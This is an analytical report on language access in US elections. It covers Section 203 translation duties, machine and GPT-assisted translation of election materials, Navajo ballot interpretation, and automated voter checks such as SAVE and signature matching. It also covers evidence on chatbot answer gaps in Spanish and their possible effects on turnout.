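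Suppose a county has 300,000 voting-age citizens, and 9,000 of them speak Vietnamese and have limited English. They make up only 3 percent and number fewer than 10,000, so Section 203 does not cover them. In a county half that size, the same 9,000 people would make up 6 percent and pass the first test. They could still fail the second if nearly all of them had finished fifth grade, although someone with ten years of schooling in Vietnam may find an English ballot as hard to read as someone who left school earlier.

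A covered place must provide election information in the minority language whenever it provides it in English. The Justice Department's *Language Minority Citizens*, its guide for local officials, applies this to registration forms, polling place notices, voter pamphlets, ballots and voters' questions on election day, in every election, including those for school boards. Translations must be accurate, and officials are responsible for choosing a dialect that local voters can use and must also offer help in person.

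Neither the law nor the guide requires a human translator, so an office may use software if the result is accurate. The law probably also covers a chatbot run by a covered office, since it applies to any "information relating to the electoral process". The law does not apply to OpenAI or Google, so their chatbots can give a Spanish speaker a less complete answer than an English speaker without breaking it.

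### An ageing list

The Census Bureau (2021) issued the current list on 8 December 2021. It names 331 counties and towns and three states, up from 263 counties and towns in 2016. The 331 are 4.1 percent of the places the Bureau assessed, but 24.2 million voting-age citizens from the covered groups live in them. Far fewer than 24.2 million need the help, because that count includes people who speak perfect English.

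The Census Bureau must update the list every five years, and Advancing Justice | AAJC, an Asian American civil rights group, expected the next update in 2026 in its report *Jurisdictions and Languages that Just Missed Coverage in 2021 Section 203 Determinations* (2022). No new list appears to have come out by early December, and in August the bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations* page still gave 2021 as the latest. Officials therefore ran the November 2026 election with a list based on surveys from 2015 to 2019, and Section 203 did not entitle a community that had since grown past a threshold to translated ballots. Section 203 expires in August 2032 unless Congress renews it.

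The list can also leave gaps between levels of government. Gwinnett County, Georgia, has more than 16,000 Spanish-speaking voters with limited English and must translate its election materials, but the state of Georgia does not have to. In 2020 the state sent voters there absentee ballot applications in English, which they had to fill in before they could get a Spanish ballot from the county. Two voters sued, but a federal judge agreed with the state and the county that nobody had broken the law, according to The Nation's *If You Can’t Speak English, Good Luck Voting in Trump’s America*.

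### Less pressure to comply

In March 2025 President Trump signed an order that made English the official language of the United States. It also withdrew a 2000 order that told federal agencies, and organisations that receive federal money, to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. Counties covered by Section 203 kept the same duties, because the 2025 order didn't forbid translation and an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress.

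Enforcement of Section 203 changed more. The attorney general can sue a place that ignores the law, and in May 2024 the Justice Department sued Pawtucket, Rhode Island, and filed a proposed settlement at the same time. In January 2025 the department's new leaders reportedly froze all new civil rights cases, and all but three career lawyers have since left its Voting Section, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The June and July 2025 entries in *Recent Activities of the Voting Section* cover voter lists, redistricting and other constitutional claims, but not language. A few weeks of entries are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the loss of staff.

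In September 2026, *A DHS email raises new questions about the Trump administration's election plans* (Parks, Joffe-Block and Bustillo, 2026) revealed that staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had shared by email a list of places that offer election materials in languages other than English. The department's acting director of border policy sent the email on 19 December 2025, and it refers to a "Criminal Checklist", according to *Email shows Trump administration eyed non-English ballots in Georgia* (Groves, 2026). The email is heavily redacted and its purpose is unclear. The list includes at least three Georgia counties, Gwinnett, Cobb and DeKalb, according to *Three Georgia counties flagged by Trump administration for using non-English election materials* (Homan, 2026).

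Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires Gwinnett County to print Spanish materials, so its place on the list isn't evidence that noncitizens vote there. The greater risk may be to translation that no law requires, because a county clerk who was thinking of adding Korean might decide it isn't worth the attention.

Voters who need help from a person have also lost some protection. Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act lets voters who can't read or write, or who have a disability, bring a helper of their choice. Arkansas bars anyone except poll workers from helping more than six voters. Arkansas United, a group that sends Spanish interpreters to polling places, sued over this limit and won in 2022, but in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that private groups cannot bring such cases. On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court allows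 a ruling that ends a tool*, 2026).

The justices gave no reasons, and their refusal does not endorse the ruling, which stands in Arkansas, Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota and South Dakota. Section 208 still applies in those states, but only the federal government can enforce it in court. Private lawsuits have driven most enforcement of the Voting Rights Act for decades. The ruling did not decide whether private groups can sue under Section 203, but a state could now try the same argument against such suits. Private plaintiffs brought the main Section 203 cases over Native languages.

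### Machine translation without a check

An office with no bilingual staff and a small budget can paste its web pages into a free translation tool. The Spanish version of one Texas county's website referred to an "election water leak" because the software had mistranslated "runoff". A tool that translates words with little context may pick the wrong sense, even when an English speaker can tell from the rest of the sentence that "runoff" means a second round of voting.

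In an undated article, McCarthy and Saldivar of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Texas report on the group's review of county election websites. Of the 88 Texas counties required to provide language help, 36 lacked adequate voting materials in Spanish. Several had relied heavily on tools such as Google Translate, and some offered no translation at all. The group wrote to all 36, and many corrected their sites at once, but several had not replied when the article was written.

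The figure of 36 counties measures poor compliance, and the review does not report how many of them had problems caused by software. Without a date, it's also impossible to tell which generation of tools made the mistakes. A current language model would be much less likely to translate an election term as a water leak. Its mistakes would probably look more like those in the 2026 chatbot audit, where fluent Spanish answers left out a deadline or an exception. An official who doesn't read Spanish is less likely to notice an omission like that than a reference to a water leak. The quick corrections suggest that many counties could have done better with little effort once somebody who read Spanish looked at the page.

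### Doña Ana County's translation assistant

Doña Ana County, in southern New Mexico, has many Spanish-speaking voters and a legal duty to translate. It used to send documents to professional translators, who took between three days and a few weeks, or hand them to bilingual staff who had other jobs. Free online tools produced Spanish that staff found too formal or slightly off. The county translated only about half of its election materials, mostly legal notices, proclamations and ballot questions.

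The county then spent about 12 weeks on a new method with a nonprofit that helps governments with technology. U.S. Digital Response's *Building a bilingual foundation for elections* sets out what they did:

1. The team reviewed the county's existing materials, interviewed staff and five bilingual election workers, and looked at the terms that neighbouring places used. This turned up English terms with several competing Spanish translations, including "early voting", "bond question" and even "ballot".
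2. The county agreed on translations and wrote them into its first English–Spanish election glossary. Many entries have a formal version for legal notices and a conversational one for social media.
3. Staff made the English originals plainer, because a clear original is easier to translate.
4. The team built an assistant on one of OpenAI's GPT models and set it up to follow the glossary. Given an English text, it writes a Spanish draft and suggests other phrasings. It also flags any term that has no Spanish equivalent or no glossary entry.
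5. For high-stakes wording, the assistant translates the Spanish back into English so that staff can compare the two versions.
6. Bilingual staff review and edit the draft, using a written set of quality criteria, before the county publishes it.

Each step catches a different kind of mistake. The glossary would settle "runoff" in advance, and the back-translation would expose the mistranslation "water leak" even to someone who knows no Spanish. It might also reveal a missing deadline. Staff still have to judge whether a phrase sounds wrong to people in Las Cruces, because an awkward Spanish sentence can come back as good English. Another reason to keep a person at the end is that a model checking its own work may repeat its misunderstanding, and *M-GATE* found models to be lenient judges of grammar.

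The county now translates close to 90 percent of its materials, including the flyers, videos and social media posts it used to publish only in English. Staff can also produce a notice themselves without waiting days for a contractor. The 90 percent figure comes from the project itself and seems to be a staff estimate, and one employee put the share at "maybe half" before and "closer to 90 percent" now. It measures how much the county translates, not whether translation raises turnout, and nobody has published a comparison of the new translations' accuracy with that of the old ones. The office also reports more followers and comments from Spanish speakers, but admits that such signals are hard to measure.

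Doña Ana County's old practice of translating only about half of its materials may have fallen short of the law. The county put legally required notices first, but the Justice Department's guide also treats a flyer about early voting as election information, which must appear in Spanish if it appears in English. If other covered counties work the way Doña Ana used to, a shortage of staff time could explain much of the gap between what Section 203 requires and what voters get, and software that speeds up drafting would help.

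The example will apply best to other Spanish-speaking areas. Spanish is one of the seven languages with the most data, the county had bilingual employees to check the drafts, and outside experts worked for free. An office that needs Hmong translations might get weaker drafts and have nobody to correct them.

### Navajo and other spoken languages

Section 203 also protects languages that people have traditionally spoken and not written, for which an election office need only give instructions and help orally. Coconino County, Arizona, must do this for Navajo, and in August 2024 county and state officials met there for two days to translate the November ballot. Votebeat's *How Arizona tackles a language barrier to provide Navajo voters a ballot* describes the second day, when they were working through 13 propositions.

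About 71,000 voting-age Arizonans speak Navajo, and roughly one in ten of them is not fluent in English. Many speakers can't read Navajo, so a group translating ballot propositions wrote a text for interpreters to learn from and for a recording that voters could play on the accessible voting machine at each polling place. One proposition was about selling fentanyl that kills someone. The group had to find another phrase after someone ruled out the word *azee'*, which means medicine, in the sense of something that heals.

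The word "abortion" was harder to translate because Navajo has no direct counterpart. Melvatha Chee, a linguist who directs the Navajo language programme at the University of New Mexico, listened to a recording of the draft. She said its phrase describes something flowing out of the belly, which is a miscarriage, and that a different verb form would show that someone causes it. She added that some interpreters deliberately soften such language to avoid offending people. A voter who heard the draft could have misunderstood what the measure would protect.

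Software can do little here for now because developers have so little Navajo data to train it on. A tool for these voters would also need to speak Navajo clearly and understand elderly speakers, since nearly all Arizonans who speak Navajo and no English are over 65. Even with a good model, the choice of wording that divided people in the room would remain. The group already had a Navajo election glossary, as Doña Ana has for Spanish, but back-translation depends on a translator who knows the language well. Chee did by ear what the assistant does for Spanish, and she wasn't part of the official process.

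Leonard Gorman, who directs the Navajo Nation Human Rights Commission, is proficient in both languages but still had trouble following the ballot recording he heard in 2022. It translated the instruction about how many candidates to choose as something like "there are two". County officials and advocates say few voters use the recording. Listening to a long ballot is slow, and many elders bring relatives or ask an interpreter for help.

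Navajo speakers also tend to get less information than English speakers. A 2019 settlement with the Navajo Nation requires a Navajo translation of Arizona's explanation of what a "yes" or "no" vote on each proposition would do. The meeting covered only the short text on the ballot. Two county officials objected that this could mislead people, and the Secretary of State's Office said it had given the counties a translation of the rest. In Alaska, lawyers in a 2013 case showed that English speakers got a pamphlet of more than 100 pages while speakers of Alaska Native languages got one page on where and when to vote. The judge ordered the state to translate everything.

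A better translation tool would not have produced the missing pages in Alaska, because the state had chosen not to translate them. The same goes for the English-only state forms in Gwinnett. Software can make translation cheaper, which weakens one excuse for not doing it, but someone still has to be willing or required to do it.

### Tools that check voters

Election offices also use automated checks that a voter may never see. The law requires states to keep their voter lists accurate, which includes removing people who have died or moved away. These checks cause harm when they flag an eligible person, who then has to prove something that other voters don't.

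| Check | How it works | Is it AI? | Who is at greater risk of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the voter moved? | Matches the voter list with other records, such as driving licences | No, database matching | Minority voters, in Wisconsin |
| Is the voter a citizen? | Looks the voter up in linked federal records | No, database matching | Naturalised citizens |
| Did the voter sign the ballot envelope? | Staff compare signatures, in some places after software has scored them | Sometimes | Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, in Washington State |

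A matching system's accuracy depends on its data and on its rule for deciding that two records belong to the same person. Better language models would not correct a citizenship record that a federal agency failed to update.

### One name, two people

A matching program usually compares names and dates of birth, sometimes with part of a Social Security number. It can mistakenly combine two people's records or fail to link records that belong to one person. The second error happens when two databases hold a name in different forms. María García López might be "Garcia Lopez" on her driving licence and "Lopez", with García as a middle name, on the voter list. Vietnamese names put the family name first, and a clerk may or may not reverse the order. Names written in another script have several English spellings. A strict rule will treat these variants as different people, while a loose rule will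 combine more records that belong to different people.

Shared names cause the opposite error. Suppose 1,000 women on a state's list are named Maria Garcia and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,262 days. They form 499,500 possible pairs, of which about 27 will share a date of birth by chance. A name shared by only 100 women gives 4,950 pairs and an average of 0.27 matches. Each Maria Garcia is therefore about ten times as likely as a woman with the rarer name to have the same name and date of birth as someone else on the list. Hispanic and Asian Americans are more concentrated in a small number of surnames than white Americans are, so a rule that treats every name alike can still make more errors with them.

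The best evidence about actual errors comes from Wisconsin, which used matched records to find people who seemed to have moved and sent them postcards asking them to confirm their address. The state put those who didn't reply on special lists at the polls. In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, Gregory Huber, Marc Meredith and colleagues (2021) found that at least 4 percent of the people on these lists then voted at the supposedly old address, and that minority voters were twice as likely to do so as white voters.

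The 4 percent is a minimum because it leaves out people who hadn't moved but didn't vote. The people it counts were able to vote, so the study measures mistaken records, not lost ballots. Minority voters may have had more faulty matches, or they may have been less likely to receive, understand or answer the postcard, and the study can't separate these explanations. Language could be part of the second explanation where the card was only in English, but the study was about race and did not test this.

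### SAVE's citizenship checks

The largest system now in use is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal service that is about 40 years old. Agencies used it to check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits, one person at a time. In 2025 DHS linked it to Social Security records, added American-born citizens and let states submit their whole voter rolls at once, as NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) explains. SAVE looks up each voter on a state's roll and returns those whom federal records list as dead or don't show to be citizens.

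A federal judge blocked the new version in June 2026, ruling that it broke privacy law. In September the Supreme Court let it run again while the case continues, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Federal law bans states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but the majority noted that officials may still investigate individuals in that period. The court had also ruled 6–3 in August that the administration could go ahead with an order to compile official lists of citizens in each state, according to the National Association of Counties' *USPS rule to restrict mail-in ballots makes its way through federal courts* (2026).

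Between May 2025 and the government's appeal in September 2026, SAVE checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about 44 in every 100,000, as potential noncitizens. A flag does not prove that a voter is a noncitizen. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) names an eligible voter, Anthony Nel, whom the system had flagged. It also reports that a Justice Department official announced in December 2025 that the checks had found several thousand noncitizens on the rolls, but neither her department nor the agency that runs SAVE would confirm to reporters that these were proven cases.

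An examination of the programme found that 22 percent of the people it flagged were citizens (News From The States, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5*, 2026). If that share held for all 28,635 people flagged, about 6,300 would be citizens. DHS, however, reports that its staff verified 98 percent of records correctly in manual reviews in 2025, down from 99 percent in 2024, and it has lowered its target from 99 to 97 percent (The Washington Times, 2026).

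The two figures measure different things. The 98 percent figure covers cases that staff reviewed by hand. It can't mean that SAVE wrongly flagged 2 percent of all voters, which would be 1.3 million people. The 22 percent figure is the share of flags that were mistaken, so of the 44 people flagged in every 100,000, about 10 would be citizens and 34 noncitizens. Even rare errors make up a large share of the flags when very few people on a list are noncitizens.

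The average risk of being wrongly flagged, 10 in 100,000, is small, but it isn't spread evenly. Immigrants can get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration does not consistently update its records when they naturalise, according to the League of Women Voters, which is suing over the system. The agency has admitted that its citizenship data are unreliable for naturalised citizens and for citizens born before 1981. If one voter in ten is naturalised and all the wrong flags fall on them, their risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the average. Naturalised citizens are much more likely than other citizens to have limited English, and many are Latino or Asian. SAVE does not use race or language, but the gaps in its records can still put these voters at higher risk.

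The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the state does next. If an official checks the voter's file and finds a naturalisation record, the voter may never know she was flagged. If the state sends a letter demanding proof by a deadline, she has to understand it in time, find her certificate and perhaps travel to an office. Section 203 covers "registration or voting notices", so a covered county would presumably have to write to her in Spanish. A state that is not covered would not have to, which could repeat the Gwinnett problem with her registration at stake. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented from the September order, warned that states might cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting.

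The government argues that blocking SAVE makes ineligible voters harder to find. The data partly support this, since most of the flags may be right and the system also found more than 260,000 people listed as dead. A state could keep that benefit by reviewing each flagged person's file before writing to her. The official who speaks to the press about "several thousand noncitizens" is treating flags as confirmed cases.

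### Comparing signatures

Mail ballots need another check, because no poll worker sees the voter. Staff compare the signature on the envelope with one or more on file, often from a driving licence or registration form. Some large counties first use image-comparison software to score how alike the signatures are. Signatures that score above a cut-off pass, and people look at the rest. This is the only one of the three checks that commonly involves AI, and a person usually makes the final decision to reject a ballot.

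A signature can vary for reasons unrelated to fraud. People sign a screen at a licensing office differently from a paper envelope, and new voters have fewer signatures on file than people who have voted for decades. A voter who grew up writing Chinese or Arabic may sometimes sign in that script and sometimes in Latin letters. Software trained mostly on Latin-script signatures could plausibly also be worse at judging others, as speech recognisers are with accents that are rare in their training data. However, published tests of signature software by voters' first language are hard to find.

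Washington State, where nearly everyone votes by mail, has better evidence about race. A 2022 report by the state auditor found that in the 2020 general election, counties rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate of white voters' ballots. The rates for Hispanic, Native American, and Asian and Pacific Islander voters were at least twice the white rate. Signature problems were the main cause of rejection. When the auditors rechecked a sample of ballots, they agreed with nearly all of the counties' decisions and found no evidence of bias.

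Election staff seem to have applied the rules consistently, but under those rules they still rejected some groups' ballots far more often. Age and voting experience may explain part of this, since minority voters are younger on average, and young and first-time voters have more trouble with signatures. The figures cover staff decisions made with and without software, so they can't show whether the software widened or narrowed the gap.

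A signature rejection is usually not final, because the voter can confirm that the signature is hers. But the notice has to reach her before the deadline, in a language she reads. If she asks a chatbot for the deadline, she may get an outdated one, as the 2026 audit found in Arizona.

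## Do these gaps change whether people vote or take part?

Nobody appears to have measured whether worse AI answers in a minority language keep people from voting. Official help in a voter's own language seems to raise turnout among citizens who speak little English, by about 11 percentage points in the best-known study. A chatbot's faulty answer could plausibly lower turnout, but only if several things go wrong one after another.

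Some Arizona voters have to confirm the signature on their ballot by a deadline. A chatbot's error makes such a voter lose her vote only if she asks it about the deadline, believes the wrong answer, doesn't hear the right one from the county or her family, and then acts too late. Researchers have measured the quality of chatbots' answers and know roughly who uses chatbots, but they know very little about what people do with the answers.

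### Who asks a chatbot about voting?

Chatbot use is now common in every large racial and ethnic group in the United States. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. The table gives the percentage of each group who use chatbots.

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian (English speakers only) |
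|---|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 46 | 49 | 49 | 70 |
| Daily | 20 | 26 | 24 | 47 |
| To search for information | 39 | 41 | 42 | 66 |
| To get news | 10 | 17 | 18 | 29 |

Hispanic and Black adults search for information this way about as often as white adults, but more of them get news from chatbots. The figures for Asian adults leave out the Korean and Vietnamese speakers who most need answers in their own language. The survey also doesn't separate Hispanic adults who ask in Spanish from those who ask in English. Many Hispanic citizens probably ask in English, since 89 percent of US-born Latinos spoke it proficiently in 2013, according to a Pew report cited by The Journalist's Resource.

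Having gotten news from a chatbot at least once also doesn't mean that someone does so regularly. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025 only 9 percent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75 percent never did.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15 percent expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21 percent among voters of colour and 12 percent among white voters. It was also 21 percent among voters under 35, but only 8 percent among those over 65. Age could matter a good deal for Spanish speakers, because about a fifth of Hispanics who did not speak English in 2013 were 65 or older. These older voters depend most on good Spanish answers but may be among the least likely to ask a chatbot.

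The pollsters recruited people through online adverts and text messages, so they probably missed voters who rarely go online. They also asked about candidates but not about deadlines or identification. Other voters may see AI answers without looking for them. States United cites a Pew finding that 60 percent of US adults read the AI summaries above search results. However, Google had begun to drop those summaries for election topics by February.

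### Do voters believe the answers and check them?

In the same poll, voters compared the accuracy of information about candidates from AI tools and from the candidates themselves. About 28 percent of voters rated the AI tools as equally or more accurate, as did 37 percent of voters of colour and nearly half of Black voters. This is only weak evidence of trust in AI, because candidates are a low standard of comparison, and 36 percent of respondents thought neither source was accurate. Voters who trust a chatbot more than a politician could still trust their county clerk more than either.

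No survey appears to have measured how often voters check what a chatbot tells them about an election, and interviews give a mixed picture. For *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reporters spoke to people who had used chatbots to fill in their ballots. A Baltimore voter opened some of the chatbot's links before voting and cut his research from about 20 hours to one. An Atlanta voter who had asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate said, "I am not sure that everything was correct." A Californian faced with 61 candidates for governor said it was the most informed voting he had ever done. All of them wanted help choosing candidates, and the article mentions nobody who asked in a language other than English.

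Checking also doesn't always work. States United cites a study, commissioned by the New York Times, in which Google's AI summaries often cited sources that did not support their claims, with error rates of 37 to 56 percent depending on the model. The study used general questions, not election ones. Checking is harder for Spanish speakers because Spanish answers came with fewer links, and a link may lead to a page in English.

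### Do they have another source?

A faulty answer does less harm to a voter who also gets an official notice she can read. California has the best data on how many limited-English voters receive one, because it records each registered voter's preferred language for election materials. *The Impact of Language Assistance on Voter Turnout* (Krogstad and Nguyen, 2026) summarises a study of these records for the policy organisation Dēmos and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund. By February 2021, just over a million voters had asked for materials in a language other than English. That was 39 percent of eligible voters with limited English in the language groups that federal or state law covers.

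The share was 60 percent for Korean speakers, 45 percent for Spanish speakers and 36 percent for Chinese speakers, but 11 percent for Tagalog speakers and 9 percent for Hindi speakers. Some of the remaining voters may manage in English or get help from relatives, while others may not know that they can ask. The records don't show which voters are in which group. This matters because a chatbot is a convenience for the first group but possibly the only source in their own language for the second.

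### What translated ballots do to turnout

The best causal evidence on language and voting comes from studies of Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act. Simply comparing covered and uncovered places would be misleading because covered places have larger, more concentrated language groups, which may vote differently for other reasons.

Two studies get around this by using the law's population thresholds. Suppose two similar counties have 9,900 and 10,100 Spanish-speaking citizens with limited English. If both counties meet the schooling test and are too large to qualify under the 5 percent rule, Section 203 covers only the second. With this method, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot turnout against the size of the language group in many places and look for a sudden jump at the threshold. If there is one, coverage is the most likely cause.

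*Translating into Votes* (Hopkins, 2011) found that Spanish-language voting assistance raised turnout among citizens who spoke little English, both in a national survey of Latinos and in returns from California's 1998 primary election. Flores and Coppock (2017), in *Do Bilinguals Respond More Favorably to Candidate Advertisements*, put the average increase at 11 points for Latinos with limited English. Hopkins also found that assistance markedly reduced support for ending bilingual education, which was on the 1998 ballot, in heavily Spanish-speaking neighbourhoods. Hopkins's 2010 working paper version reports hints of a backlash in mostly white precincts, though this effect was smaller and less certain.

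Fraga and Merseth (2016), in *Examining the Causal Impact of the Voting Rights Act Language Minority Provisions*, applied the same design to individual voter records from the 2012 election in 1,465 counties and municipalities. They found that coverage significantly raised voter registration among Latinos and turnout among Asian Americans. In their summary, they do not report a significant rise in Latino turnout or Asian American registration.

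*The Effects of Section 203 Language Access Coverage* (UCLA Voting Rights Project, 2025) estimates that coverage raises Asian American turnout by 15 to 18 points, which is hard to explain by translation alone. If a third of Asian American citizens in covered places had limited English and only they responded, their turnout would have to rise by at least 45 points. Either language help also encourages people who speak English well to vote, as some research suggests, or the estimate is too high.

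Threshold studies estimate the effect of coverage in places near the coverage threshold. They are less informative about places far above it, such as Los Angeles County, or far below it, such as a town with 200 Hmong speakers. They also measure the combined effect of everything that coverage brings, including notices and help at the polls, so they can't isolate the effect of the translated ballot itself.

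### Newer and weaker comparisons

The UCLA researchers compared how turnout changed from 2016 to 2020 in covered and uncovered counties, giving more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in education, earlier turnout and the size of their Latino or Asian American electorate. In covered counties, turnout rose about 3 percentage points more among Latinos and about 6 points more among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

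These estimates are less convincing than the threshold results. The average Latino limited-English rate was about 8.5 percent in covered counties and 1 percent in the others, which left few comparable uncovered counties, and weighting can't fix that. Many of the covered counties had also provided translations for years before 2016, so the 2020 increase can't simply be the effect of introducing translations.

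The California records show how unstable such comparisons can be. The table gives estimated 2020 turnout, in percent, among registered voters who had said they preferred materials in a language other than English. Federal law requires a translated ballot that voters can cast, while state law requires only a translated sample ballot for reference.

| Language group | No required translation | State law | Federal law |
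|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 51 | 67 | 64 |
| Korean | 51 | 55 | 63 |
| Vietnamese | 59 | 73 | 69 |
| Khmer | 58 | 65 | 66 |
| Chinese | 69 | 76 | 64 |

Most groups voted at higher rates where a law required translation. But Filipino, Vietnamese and Chinese voters turned out at higher rates under the weaker state requirement than under the federal one, and Chinese voters under federal coverage turned out at a lower rate than those with no coverage. Differences between the counties must explain some of this. Krogstad and Nguyen acknowledge that data from a single election can't prove cause. Estimated turnout among Spanish speakers was 65 percent under federal law and 54 percent under state law, but too few of them lived in counties with no required translation to allow a comparison.

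Legal oversight may explain part of the benefit credited to translation. Harrison and Gamino (2025), in *Re‐righting the law*, found that turnout among language minorities held steady in counties protected by the Voting Rights Act and fell elsewhere. They attribute most of the differences they found to preclearance, which required certain places to get federal approval before changing their election procedures. The Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places were covered in 2013. Preclearance is less of a problem for the threshold studies, because it depended on a separate formula and should not change abruptly at the Section 203 line.

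Contacting voters in their own language doesn't always raise turnout. Flores and Coppock describe two experiments that randomly assigned Latino voters to get-out-the-vote messages in English or Spanish. The Spanish messages did no better, even among people whose main language was Spanish, and in one experiment they did worse. A reminder to vote mostly encourages people, whereas a translated ballot gives them information they need. Chatbot answers about deadlines and identification are more like the ballot.

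Even so, the 11-point gain doesn't mean that bad chatbot answers would cause an 11-point loss. Hopkins measured the effect of giving official help in Spanish to voters who had little of it before. A chatbot answer that leaves out a deadline still gives the voter some information, and she may have other help.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

The following table is an illustration, not an estimate of votes lost. It starts with 100,000 Spanish-speaking citizens who each ask a chatbot one question in Spanish about how to vote. The 16 percent is the difference between English and Spanish answers in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, which found that 71 percent of English answers and 55 percent of Spanish ones were accurate and complete. The other percentages in the table are invented because nobody has measured them.

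| Step | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra faulty answers compared with English (16%, measured) | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| The voter relies on the answer without checking (30% or 80%) | 4,800 | 12,800 |
| The fault concerns something she has to do (10% or 40%) | 480 | 5,120 |
| Nothing else corrects her in time (20% or 60%) | 96 | 3,072 |
| She loses a vote she would otherwise have cast (25% or 75%) | 24 | 2,304 |

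The language gap leads to an estimated 24 lost votes in one column and 2,304 in the other. No single assumption differs by more than a factor of four, but together they change the result 96-fold. Either column would be defensible on current evidence, so any estimate of how many voters poor Spanish answers disenfranchise depends mostly on its assumptions.

The measured figure is also uncertain. It averages six chatbots, but ChatGPT is by far the most used, and the gap for OpenAI's model was 7 points. Using that gap lowers the results to about 10 and 1,000 votes. The Spanish answers may also have improved between the audit in June and the election. On 20 October, OpenAI announced that registration rules and deadlines compiled by the nonprofit Democracy Works were available in ChatGPT across languages. But a voter who asks several questions is more likely to get at least one faulty answer.

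Other forms of participation are even harder to trace. In the survey by Liang and Wassink, about half of the dialect speakers said they stopped using voice technology that misunderstood them, and the social media users interviewed by Elswah and colleagues said they changed how they wrote to avoid moderation. But nobody followed either group to find out whether they also stopped phoning public offices or discussing politics.

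### Is a flawed answer better than none?

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Times that "it is important to think about what is the alternative," since most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have told them to search the internet rather than use AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

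His argument is stronger for people whom official sources don't serve. In Los Angeles County, 123 precincts have enough Arabic speakers to meet the population threshold in state law, but the county isn't required to translate their ballots, because California generally follows the federal list of languages. The strongest models score almost as well in Arabic as in English on exam questions, so a chatbot could plausibly help these voters a great deal. California doesn't require ballots in Haitian Creole either, but developers have much less text in that language, so a chatbot's answers may be worse. Hopkins's result supports the argument, since it implies that having nothing in their own language already keeps some people from voting.

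To establish this position, researchers would need to show that people who ask a chatbot in a minority language end up better informed, and more likely to cast a valid ballot, than similar people who rely on their previous sources. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned trial that would cover part of this test. It will compare a nonpartisan AI assistant, built by the nonprofit VoteMate, with other tools that voters use. The main outcome is whether voters know enough to make informed choices on their ballots, not whether they vote.

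The opposing view is that a confident but incomplete answer can be worse than no answer. A voter who gets a fluent, mostly correct answer has no reason to keep looking, whereas one who finds no Spanish page knows she still has a question and may phone the election office or ask a relative. This is plausible, and the audit found many such answers, but the argument depends on the chatbot replacing a better source. To show that, researchers would have to give some people an incomplete answer and others only a referral to the election office, then check who knows the deadline. The objection would hold if those who got the incomplete answer looked no further and knew less.

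Overton adds that errors fall on people whom the system already serves badly. He argues that AI, left unchecked, will worsen existing problems such as voter suppression and the dilution of minority votes. Turnout was already unequal in California in 2020, at 75 percent among eligible white voters, 64 percent among Black voters, 60 percent among Asian voters and 55 percent among Latino voters, according to figures cited by Krogstad and Nguyen. Overton has since accepted that some AI tools, used appropriately, could reduce turnout gaps, but he warns that some of the optimists' proposals could worsen racial disparities in political power.

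Of the 100,000 Spanish answers in the illustration, 45,000 are faulty, including those that would have been faulty in English too. They prevent about 68 votes under the low assumptions and 6,480 under the high ones. The other 55,000 answers are complete. In the low case, the chatbots would raise turnout overall if more than 0.12 percent of these complete answers led someone to vote who otherwise wouldn't have. In the high case, the figure is 12 percent. An effect of 0.12 percent is plausible, but 12 percent from one chatbot answer is hard to believe because it would exceed what Hopkins found for official language assistance. Whether the chatbots are likely to raise or lower turnout therefore depends on the same unmeasured behaviour as the size of the effect.

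Velez and Overton could also both be right, because they are comparing different things. Chatbots could help Spanish speakers vote while helping English speakers more, which would raise turnout in both groups and widen the gap between them. If complete answers had the same effect in both languages and faulty answers did no harm, for every 100 extra votes among English speakers there would be about 77 among the same number of Spanish speakers. The gap would widen unless a complete answer were at least about 1.3 times as likely to get a Spanish speaker to vote as an English speaker. That may well be true of citizens who speak little English, whose turnout responded to official help in Hopkins's study. It is less likely for bilingual voters, who could have asked in English.

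## What could close the gaps, and what is known to work?

Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested few. The clearest gains have come from newer models, which translate small languages much better than older ones, and from people checking the software's output, as Doña Ana County's bilingual staff do. Neither newer models nor human checking is certain to fix chatbots' incomplete Spanish answers about voting. To find out whether anything does, someone would have to test chatbots regularly on real voting questions in several languages, but the scores companies publish come mostly from translated exams.

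### Why translated exams fall short

A model's score on a translated exam depends heavily on skills that have little to do with language. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted the mistakes that one open-weight Qwen model made on a translated maths competition. In French, Russian and Thai, the model understood every question it got wrong, and all its mistakes were in reasoning. If the next version scores higher in Thai, it may only have become better at maths.

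A translated test also reflects the concerns of the people who wrote the original. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West but may barely appear in a Western health test translated into Hindi. A civics exam has a similar weakness, since a model can correctly state how many senators each state has but be unable to explain what happens to a voter who forgets her identification.

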